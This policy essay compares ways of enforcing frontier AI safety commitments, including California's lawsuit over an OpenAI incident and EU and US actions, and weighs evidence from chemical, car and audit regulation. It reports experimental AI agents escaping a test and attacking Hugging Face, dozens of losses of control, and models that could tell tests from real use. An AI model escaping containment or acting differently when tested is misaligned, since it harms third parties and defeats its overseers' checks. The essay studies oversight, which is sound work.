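It is also unclear which of OpenAI's promises SB 53 makes binding. In February, Nolan reported the Midas Project's view that the commitments in the Preparedness Framework were legally binding in California, but in July Nolan described the same document as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI had published its separate Frontier Governance Framework in May. If SB 53 covers that document instead, OpenAI might break the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development without violating the law. The state could try to show that the newer document incorporates the older one, but that would add another dispute to the case.

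The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 gives the attorney general no specific power to make a company change its testing, but a court can order changes under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Lawyers can draw on decades of decisions about those older laws, but nobody knows how a judge would count violations of SB 53 or interpret an ambiguous safety framework.

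A second allegation by the Midas Project might be easier to pursue under SB 53. In September, the group accused OpenAI of releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A court could check whether OpenAI published a document far more easily than whether a model had long-range autonomy. SB 53 also requires a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments by the time of release, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the duty was voluntary.

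If the state wins without relying on SB 53, developers may conclude that they should worry less about the new statute and more about their public statements. That could make them more truthful or lead them to promise less. A developer that had never mentioned its monitoring would be harder to sue for deception, although it could still face a claim that its testing was unfair or a nuisance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will matter elsewhere, and New York has already modeled its law on California's.

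### What the lawsuit could cost OpenAI

Bonta is asking for court orders to end the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. He also wants civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, and any profits from the alleged violations.

The penalties depend almost entirely on how the court counts violations. According to Xinhua, the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Counting each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants would give $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). Counting all 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack would give $3.5 million. Courts can also count misleading communications, and if OpenAI's assurances reached 100,000 Californian customers, the same formula would give $500 million. The law might allow a penalty that large, but judges have discretion over the count, so $500 million is not a prediction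 of what OpenAI would pay.

The profits may be even harder to calculate. Nobody bought the experimental model that escaped, so the state would probably have to show that careless testing saved OpenAI money or let it release a later model sooner. A court order about future tests could matter more. If a judge required a physically separate testing network or a human monitor for every long experiment, OpenAI might have to slow its research, which no fine would require.

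Public nuisance is the less predictable part of the case. A public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people, and California Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Economists would call this cost an externality, because OpenAI gains from faster tests while other companies pay for part of the security.

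California courts have applied nuisance law to dangerous products. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, and the companies settled for $305 million two years later. Other states have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because a manufacturer doesn't control its product after selling it. That reasoning would help OpenAI less, because its agents were running in its own experiment. OpenAI could argue instead that it has since fixed the problem and that a fear of future attacks is too speculative to be a nuisance.

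The state's case against OpenAI may take years. California sued Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh implants in 2016 and won in the appeals court in 2022. OpenAI would release many new models in that time. A judge could order temporary changes sooner, or the parties could settle. OpenAI might prefer to settle if it would otherwise have to give the state's lawyers its internal messages about safety.

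The nonprofits that sued all five developers can seek court orders under California's Unfair Competition Law, but only public prosecutors can obtain civil penalties. The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court made this somewhat easier for organizations in 2023, when it held that an association could qualify if it had diverted staff time to counter the practice it was suing over.

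### The AI Office's first months with enforcement powers

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had signed the EU code, which gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. An attack on another company by hundreds of agents would probably qualify. The Office can also examine whether OpenAI properly assessed the danger of its models, without deciding what "Critical" means in the Preparedness Framework.

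The Office could ask about events in July, because OpenAI's duties for newer models already applied, but penalizing those events would be harder because EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The European Commission would have a stronger case for a fine if OpenAI withheld information in response to a formal request after August 2, or failed to correct weaknesses that continued past that date. A penalty involving the unreleased system would also be harder to justify, because the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, even though the code expects signatories to manage risks during development.

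The Commission has said it will start with technical compliance dialogues, which are informal and largely confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are asking a developer hard questions or merely exchanging documents with it. A formal request to restrict a model, or a fine, would be much better evidence that the Commission was constraining a company.

Four months is too short to judge the Office by its fines. The Commission must hear a company before fining it, and it has moved slowly under comparable laws. In December 2023 it opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It fined X €120 million two years later, its first fine under that act. A frontier developer could replace its leading model several times in that period.

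There is a reasonable case for beginning with talks, especially for an office with few specialists. A company may describe an incident more fully to an official who wants to fix it than to a prosecutor who wants to prove a violation. California, for example, sued OpenAI only 47 days after serving its subpoena and still says it lacks the basic details. If talks led OpenAI to isolate its test systems within a few weeks, Europeans would be safer than if the Commission won a fine two years later.

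The case for talks depends on the company expecting something worse if the talks fail. Providers' neglect of the training summaries suggests that goodwill alone is not enough. The Office can now threaten fines, but a company may doubt that a small unit would impose them soon. Confidentiality makes the problem worse because other developers can't learn what the regulator requires, and the public can't tell whether a company has been stubborn. The Office could answer some of this criticism by publishing how many incidents it has received, how many models it has examined and how many companies changed their safeguards as a result, without naming the companies.

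### Export controls on Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6

The US government acted much faster in June. On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from the market for 19 days, until July 1. The department did this without a court judgment or a new AI statute.

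Anthropic had made the models generally available only that month, after voluntarily holding Mythos back. The government could restrict the models under export-control law whether or not Anthropic had kept its safety commitments.

The directive clearly constrained Anthropic in the short term, since a company wouldn't normally withdraw its best products within days of launching them. Its effect on safety is harder to establish. A delay helps if a company uses it to test a model or repair a safeguard, or if defenders use it to fix vulnerable software. Otherwise, it only postpones the risk, in this case by 19 days. A restriction on foreign users also wouldn't have stopped agents from escaping a laboratory in the United States.

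OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This was formally voluntary, so it belongs with pledges to government. But the government had already shown with Anthropic that it could use export controls against a model. If OpenAI agreed because it feared a similar directive, state power constrained it without an order. The request may have changed little if OpenAI already wanted a gradual launch for commercial or safety reasons.

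GPT-5.6 Sol was then one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. Limiting its release could reduce the number of customers able to misuse it, but OpenAI could continue testing it internally. Officials worried about loss of control would need some authority over how a developer trains and tests models, as well as when it sells them.

### How the actions compare

The actions had different purposes, so a faster one isn't necessarily better. As a rough estimate, a 19-day withdrawal would cost the invented company about $19 million, at $30 million in lost sales a month. To penalize a single defendant by the same amount, California would need 7,600 violations at $2,500 each, or 19 violations of SB 53 at the maximum penalty.

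| State action | Legal basis | Speed | Cost to the company | Openness to review | Link to a safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | 118 days from disclosure to lawsuit; a judgment could take years | Uncertain penalties, possible loss of profits and court-ordered changes to testing | High: a public court case with a right of appeal | Partial: the state alleges that OpenAI misdescribed its safeguards and broke its own policies |
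| The AI Office's compliance dialogues | EU AI Act, with the code as a benchmark | Talks can start quickly; formal penalties take longer | Staff time and any agreed safeguards, with large fines possible later | Low during talks; the EU's Court of Justice can review fines | Potentially direct for companies that signed the code |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Export-control law | Withdrawal from June 12 to July 1 | 19 days without two leading models | Low: courts have less scope to review these decisions | None required by law |
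| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Government request | Before general release | Delayed or reduced sales | Very low: a court has little to review if a company agrees | None apparent from the request |

Export controls changed a developer's conduct fastest, but outsiders had the least assurance that officials had a good safety reason for using them. A government could use the same power against a reckless company, a careful company or a company that had annoyed it. Developers that can't predict what will get them restricted have more reason to seek favor with officials than to improve a particular safeguard.

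California must state its accusations publicly and prove them, and OpenAI can contest each one. This protects the company from arbitrary treatment and may eventually give other developers a clear rule about safety claims. It also means the state acted after the attack and may not obtain a final order until OpenAI has replaced the models involved several times.

The EU has the best legal tools for acting between those extremes, because its officials can examine a model, demand a particular safeguard and restrict the model if the company refuses. Using those tools against a major developer would matter more than collecting a fine in the first year. A published decision requiring a company to strengthen its tests, with reasons a court could review, would be the first strong evidence that the EU's combination of code and law can enforce a burdensome safety commitment.

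## Measured effects of voluntary and enforced rules in other industries

One lawsuit and four months of European enforcement are too little evidence to show how a type of rule usually affects companies. Older industries provide better evidence because researchers could compare hundreds or thousands of plants, some under a rule and some not, over several years. Most of this research covers pollution and workplace safety, where harm is fairly easy to count.

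Voluntary programs are hard to evaluate because companies choose whether to join. A program that attracts the cleanest companies looks good even if it changes nothing. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), from the American Chemistry Council, a US trade association, reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. But it gives no figure for non-members, which may have done better or worse.

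### A code that the chemical industry enforced on itself

The American Chemistry Council's program, Responsible Care, is one of the best-studied cases of an industry regulating itself. American chemical companies created it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The council, their trade association, required every member to adopt it.

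*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the chemical industry's Responsible Care code contained more than 100 management practices but set no required results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose its own target and could have complied by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and the industry association had never expelled one for falling short. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." A frontier developer with only a company policy is in much the same position.

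King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data that companies must report by law. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that members didn't improve faster, but weaker evidence that the program slowed their improvement.

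Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the same years. A member could truthfully say that it had followed the code and cut its pollution sharply, but companies outside the program did at least as well.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. If local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant persuades the company to join, its Louisiana plant also enters the program, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Using cases like this, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this is equivalent to losing about three and a half years of progress.

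The size of that increase is less certain than the absence of a reduction. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger covering 2,735 plants, found no reduction on average. Only some versions of its analysis showed an increase in toxicity-weighted air pollution per worker, of 7% to 9%. It is also unclear why joining would make a plant dirtier. Membership may have reassured regulators and campaigners, so managers felt less pressure to spend money on reducing pollution.

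### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

The same two economists found a better result for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same period and estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

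The larger figure is shaky. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of this research, report that it was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers use. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Their model implies that without the program, member plants would have had 4.31 such accidents per 100 plants a year, but 6.70 for a narrower group, accidents involving the production process or violations related to the code. The narrower group can't contain more accidents than the full set, so neither figure should be taken literally. The matching estimate, 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants a year, is more believable. Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, so this would be a cut of about 29%.

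Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with pollution to differences in who benefits and who pays. An explosion injures the company's own workers, damages its plant and raises its insurance costs. Closer attention from senior managers can prevent some explosions at fairly low cost, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the benefit goes mostly to people outside the company. Many of the pollutants were unregulated, so companies did not avoid fines by reducing them.

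If the same logic holds for frontier AI, voluntary policies should do most to prevent harms to the developer itself, such as the theft of its model weights or an agent damaging its research systems. They should do least where a safeguard is expensive and the harm falls on people outside the company, such as when a customer uses a model to make a weapon. Anthropic's biology filters are evidence against a simple version of this prediction, because the company kept them despite their cost. But a widely reported attack involving its model would also hurt Anthropic, so its interests overlap with the public's more than those of a company releasing a chemical that nobody can trace to it.

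Companies can also gain from a code that does little for the public. When one chemical company has an accident, investors and customers may think worse of all of them. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that this spillover grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the companies formed their self-regulatory body. Members may have deserved some of the resulting trust, given the accident results, but it is hard to see what they had done about pollution to earn it.

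### Compulsory certification

Responsible Care added an outside check to self-grading by making third-party certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

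Neither result proves that certification had no effect. Accidents in particular are rare enough that a modest improvement could go unnoticed. Certification may also have added little to what the law already required. According to Quality Digest, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002 because regulation had caught up. Auditors could also confirm that a company had the required procedures even if its emissions had not fallen.

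In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King lists impartial checking and outside pressure, from either campaigners or the threat of regulation, among the features that effective programs share. Certification adds a check, but a bad result matters only if someone is prepared to act on it.

### A pledge to the US government

In 1995 the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set up Climate Challenge, under which utilities pledged to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The industry wanted to head off climate legislation, and the program had no penalties, so it closely resembles a pledge to government by frontier developers.

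*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compares carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000 across 132 large utilities, which produced 61% of the electricity generated by American utilities. It separates early joiners, which signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, from late joiners, which signed between late 1995 and 1998. Early joiners cut their emissions rate significantly more than utilities that never joined. Neither late joiners nor participants as a whole did better than non-participants.

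The early joiners had helped negotiate the terms. They also faced more political pressure in their states, depended more on regulators and were more visible to the public. Late joiners had invested less in controlling air pollution, and they joined when less was at stake. By October 1996 the government had announced that participants' promises equaled almost half of the cuts the United States had pledged internationally. A utility that signed after that could share the credit without much fear that its inaction would make the program fail.

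The pledge's own effect is hard to isolate, even for the early group. Delmas and Montes-Sancho modeled which utilities would join and used those predictions to estimate the effect on emissions, but a utility facing a determined state regulator might have cut emissions anyway. Only 18 of the program's 124 agreements came after the ceremony. That count is rough because some agreements covered several utilities, but it suggests that late joiners alone can't explain the lack of an overall effect, and that the early joiners' advantage was probably modest.

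The first seven companies to sign the 2023 White House pledge similarly scored well above the next eight. Those scores don't show how much companies changed after signing, so the two gaps may have different causes. Still, the pattern is a reason to give later signatures on a new pledge less weight.

### Promises made to a regulator that inspects

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep a promise to police themselves, using data on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Some of these plants had committed to find, report and fix their own violations under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that do so.

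Plants were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records, where the public most needed self-policing to work, were also less likely to keep the commitment.

The finding about threats complicates the theory that companies volunteer more when they fear a law. A company may sign something because of a threat, but if it signs only to make the threat go away, it has little reason to continue afterwards unless it is regularly inspected. The White House Accord has government backing but no inspectors, whereas the AI Office can demand documents and test a model. Short and Toffel's results favor the AI Office's arrangement, but Short and Toffel couldn't randomly assign plants to more or less surveillance, and regulators may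 watch some plants more closely for reasons that also affect compliance.

### Telling the public

Disclosure requirements have a better record than voluntary codes, at least when the public learns something specific. In 1996 Congress required American water suppliers to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that requiring larger suppliers to mail the report to every customer reduced those suppliers' total violations by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Most people can't change their water company, so the pressure probably came more from complaints and local politics than from lost sales.

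Bad publicity for one company can also influence others. From 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff. In *Regulation by Shaming*, the economist Matthew Johnson (2020) compared violations near workplaces just above the cutoff with violations near those just below it. Workplaces on either side of the cutoff had committed similar violations, so the main difference was the press release. After a press release, other workplaces nearby in the same sector had about 73% fewer violations. Johnson calculated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

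California's SB 53 offers only part of this. A water report compares measured contamination with a limit set by the state, and a press release from the safety agency announces an official finding. Under SB 53, by contrast, each company writes its own framework, and the public sees incidents only as anonymized totals, so customers can't tell which developers had a critical safety incident. New York and California could bring their laws closer to the successful cases by naming the developer and describing the violation once officials have confirmed it.

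### Inspections

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) has unusually clean data because California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. The study compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that could have been chosen but weren't. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

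An older estimate supports this. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (1989) used records from 6,842 American factories between 1979 and 1985 and predicted that 10% more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. Such effects are worthwhile but much smaller than people might expect from government enforcement.

More inspections don't always improve compliance much. In a 2018 paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described an experiment with 960 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution regulator doubled the rate of inspection at half of them but had to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Officials already roughly knew which plants polluted most and visited them often, so the random visits found fewer extreme polluters. The economists estimated that inspections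 the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

Choosing whom to visit is a smaller problem with five or ten frontier developers, because a regulator could examine all of them, but it would still have to choose what to examine. An inspector who samples test records at random may spend weeks on routine results. A tip from an employee about an unmonitored agent would let the inspector ask for those logs first, which is a reason to combine inspections with good protection for whistleblowers.

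### What changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Alongside the inspections, the four economists ran another experiment in Gujarat that bears more directly on AI. Since 1996 a court order had required heavily polluting plants there to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

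*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the third-party audit system produced mostly false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the other half had four changes:

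- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit depending on how well their readings matched the rechecks.

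Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent engineers who measured the same plants found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant looks legal without looking suspiciously clean. The engineers found only 19% of readings in that range.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants where someone other than the plant had chosen and paid them. The improvement therefore came mainly from changed incentives rather than more honest auditors. It wasn't complete, since auditors still reported more readings just under the limit than the engineers did.

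Plants also cut their pollution, mostly in water, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants' readings are spread). This average depended partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the cuts came almost entirely from the worst polluters.

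This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity or water in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore put the heaviest polluters at the greatest risk of punishment. If the regulator had ignored the reports, more accurate audits might have improved the records without reducing water pollution.

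Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, although other things could have changed that year. The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They also warned that the results might fade after two years, for instance if the engineers doing the rechecks colluded with the auditors.

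### AI companies that hire their own auditors

The White House Accord promises an external auditor but, as far as its public terms show, leaves each developer to hire one. Duflo and colleagues wrote that the audited party did the hiring in every audit market they knew of, so frontier AI would be following normal practice. That practice can work badly, as it did in Gujarat.

In the hypothetical company's biology test, a small favor from the grader would be enough to change the outcome. The ratio of 2.25 (18 correct steps to 8) was just above the threshold of 2. If a lenient grader rejected three of the 18 steps as too vague, the ratio would fall to 1.88 and the company could skip its $30 million filter without anyone inventing data. In Gujarat, a suspicious cluster of readings across hundreds of plants exposed the auditors. A regulator with five developers would see too few results to detect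 such a pattern, so it would have to regrade the tests.

Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year in profit from a company it audits and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If an unwelcome report halves its chance of keeping the contract, reporting honestly costs it $2.5 million on average. With a 20% chance that someone rechecks the grading, the penalty for a false report would have to be at least $12.5 million (2.5 ÷ 0.2) to remove the incentive to lie. A penalty that large might bankrupt a small evaluator. If a public body assigns the auditor and pays it from a levy on developers, the auditor loses no money by reporting honestly, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

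A government could copy most of the Gujarat design. The AI Office or a state regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each developer and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests. Yearly rotation would waste effort, because an evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing. Giving an evaluator access to model weights also creates another way for thieves to reach them, so the developer would need the right to object to an evaluator on stated security grounds, though not to choose one.

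The shortage of evaluators is a harder problem, because random assignment does little if only two or three organizations can do the work and all of them want to stay on good terms with the leading developers. A small market may help in one way, because an evaluator with a few famous clients has more reputation to lose. METR published unwelcome criticism of Anthropic's risk reports even though Anthropic could have vetoed at least one of the reviews. But Duflo and colleagues note that market concentration was not enough to keep American financial reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

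Rechecking also requires a question with a right answer. Two laboratories that test the same water should get nearly the same number, but two evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. Paying evaluators to agree with a second opinion could reward whoever gives the most conventional answer. The Gujarat method is better suited to narrower questions, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether the grading was fair, whether a filter was switched on, and what share of an agent's actions the company monitored. An unannounced check might have found Anthropic's eleven-month gap in a classifier.

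### A few developers, fast change and rare disasters

The table sets each result beside the most similar level of state involvement and the main difficulty in applying it to frontier AI.

| Rule in another industry | Closest level for frontier AI | Measured result | Main difficulty in applying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, with self-assessment | Company policy | No cut in pollution; fewer accidents, by an uncertain amount | Each AI developer writes its own code, with no shared association to exert pressure |
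| Responsible Care, with compulsory certification | Company policy with an outside check | No detectable change | Much of the chemical code had already become law |
| Climate Challenge | Pledge to government | Early joiners improved; participants overall did not | Emissions are much easier to measure than AI safety |
| Self-policing under surveillance | Pledge to government, with inspection added | Better follow-through where regulators watched closely | Current AI pledges include no inspectors |
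| Mailed water reports | Duty to publish and follow | 30% to 44% fewer violations | Water reports use limits set by the state |
| Press releases on safety violations | Duty to publish and follow, with official findings added | One release had the effect of 210 inspections | Officials need confirmed violations to announce |
| Random workplace inspections | Government-backed code, through the powers of the underlying law | 9.4% fewer injuries | Injuries are common enough to count |
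| Reformed pollution audits | Any level with outside auditors | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance | Many AI tests have no agreed right answer |

Such studies are almost impossible to repeat for AI because there are so few developers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out in their earlier draft that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to adopt self-regulation at the same time, which leaves no non-adopters to compare them with. Most leading AI developers likewise published safety frameworks within about two years of each other.

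Having few companies may still make self-regulation work better than it did in chemicals. A small chemical company could rely on others to protect the industry's reputation, but a leading AI developer is too prominent to do so unnoticed. King and Lenox noted that self-regulation had a better reputation in nuclear power, but that industry also had limited competition and a regulator ready to step in. Frontier AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete as hard as chemical companies.

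AI changes quickly, which weakens the case for applying exact percentages from other industries to it. A factory inspector can learn what a dangerous machine looks like and use that knowledge for decades. King and Lenox could track the same 246 chemicals for ten years, but a test of AI capabilities may be useless after one year. If half of what an inspector learns goes out of date each year, a 9.4% improvement might disappear before anyone measured it. The findings about incentives should last longer, because auditors want to please whoever pays them regardless of the technology.

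The most serious limit is that disasters are rare, and even the chemical industry had barely enough accidents to study. Its 304 accidents occurred over 23,780 plant-years (one plant observed for one year), a rate of about 1.3% per plant per year. Ten AI developers would produce only 100 developer-years in a decade. If each had a 1.3% chance of a catastrophe every year, the chance of a decade with none would be about 28%. A rule that cut the risk by 69% would raise that chance to about 67%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only about 2.4 times as likely under that rule as under one that had no effect, and evidence that a rule didn't work would come only from a catastrophe.

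Regulators will have to count less serious events instead, such as agents escaping a test, safeguards failing and attempts to steal weights. These are common enough to compare, since OpenAI alone reported more than 80 losses of control to California. But the company that looks hardest for such events may appear the most dangerous. King and Lenox had the same worry about chemical companies that reported their emissions more carefully. They could study the industry only because a federal law had required every large plant to report its toxic emissions in a standard form since 1987. Frontier AI has no equivalent, and without one even a regulator with strong powers would struggle to learn whether using those powers had made anyone safer.

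## Industries that moved from one level of state involvement to another

Researchers can compare chemical plants inside and outside a program because there are thousands of them, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Another approach is to compare one industry's behavior before and after its rules change. This needs no comparison group, although fuel prices, technology and politics may change at the same time.

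### European cars, from a pledge to a legal limit

In 1998 Europe's carmakers in effect made a pledge to government. Their association, ACEA, promised its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, 25% below the 1995 level of 186 g/km, according to DieselNet's *EU*. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same level by 2009. The European Commission formally recognized these commitments, according to a later EU regulation, but nobody could fine a carmaker for missing the target. The target was also collective, so a company that sold heavier cars could hope its competitors would make up the difference.

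Emissions fell steeply in the late 1990s and then barely changed after 2001, according to Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal*. An EU source told the outlet that people in the Commission commonly expected the industry to miss the target but considered it "politically incorrect" to say so. The campaign group Transport & Environment complained in *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars* that the official monitoring reports were regularly late. In 2008 new cars averaged about 154 g/km, so carmakers had delivered about 32 g/km of the promised 46 g/km cut.

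The EU replaced the pledge with a regulation in 2009. It set an average limit of 130 g/km, which applied to 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015, according to the International Energy Agency's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*. Each company now had its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and faced its own fines for exceeding it. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by 5 g/km would have owed €235 million under the original scale.

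The official average fell below 130 g/km in 2013, two years early, and reached about 120 g/km in 2015. It fell by about 4.9 grams a year between 2008 and 2015, compared with about 2.5 grams a year under the pledge.

The law was one of several causes. Carmakers launched fuel-saving models in 2008 in response to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new taxes based on emissions, according to Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009). A recession then reduced car sales, and several governments paid people to scrap old cars, which helped sales of small new ones.

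The law's effect is clearer in later years. The next target, 95 g/km, did not apply until 2020, and the official average rose from about 118 g/km in 2016 to about 122 in 2019. In 2020 it fell to about 108, as the market share of electric and plug-in hybrid cars roughly tripled within a year. Carmakers could meet the target with an average of 108 partly because the law excluded the highest-emitting 5% of their cars and counted the cleanest ones twice. They could probably have sold more electric cars earlier, but they had little legal reason to do so until those sales counted toward a target.

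### How carmakers gamed the laboratory test

The official figures came from a laboratory test, and carmakers improved their test results more than they cut fuel use on the road. They could legally test a car with a fully charged battery and low-resistance tyres, and declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 40% more by 2015. The gap widened fastest after about 2008, when emissions began to determine taxes and fines.

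Official emissions fell by about 34 g/km between 2008 and 2015. But if emissions on the road were roughly 15% above the official figure in 2008, they fell by only about 9 g/km, from about 177 (154 × 1.15) to about 168 (120 × 1.4). That may be no faster than under the pledge. The binding limit clearly changed what carmakers did, but much of the change was in how they prepared for the test.

Volkswagen went further and broke the law by installing software in its diesel cars that recognized a laboratory test and reduced emissions of nitrogen oxides, a different pollutant, only during the test. American regulators revealed this in 2015. AI models that can tell tests from real use create a similar problem, but a model may learn to do this without any engineer intending it.

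A developer could also game a capability test without cheating. Suppose the invented company gives the novices with only a search engine an extra day, and they get 10 steps right instead of 8. The novices with the model still get 18, so the ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.8 and the model no longer crosses the threshold of 2. The company could defend the extra day as more realistic. A regulator could prevent this only by setting the test conditions itself or repeating the test.

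The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test for cars in 2017 and later required new cars to record their fuel use on the road. In the first results, petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures, largely because drivers charged them less often than the test assumed. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to track how often safeguards fail in deployed models, as well as how models score before release.

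### Sugar in British food and drink

Britain tried both a voluntary programme and a tax to reduce sugar in food and drink over the same years. In 2016 the government asked food companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the products that contributed most to children's intake, with no penalty for missing the target. In March 2016 it also announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, which took effect in April 2018. Producers pay nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml, a lower rate per litre on drinks with at least 5 but less than 8 grams, and a higher rate on drinks with 8 grams or more. The levy is close to the state approval level because the state sets the standard, although companies can pay to exceed it.

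The table gives official results for products sold in shops, from the UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022).

| Products | Rule | Years | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|---|
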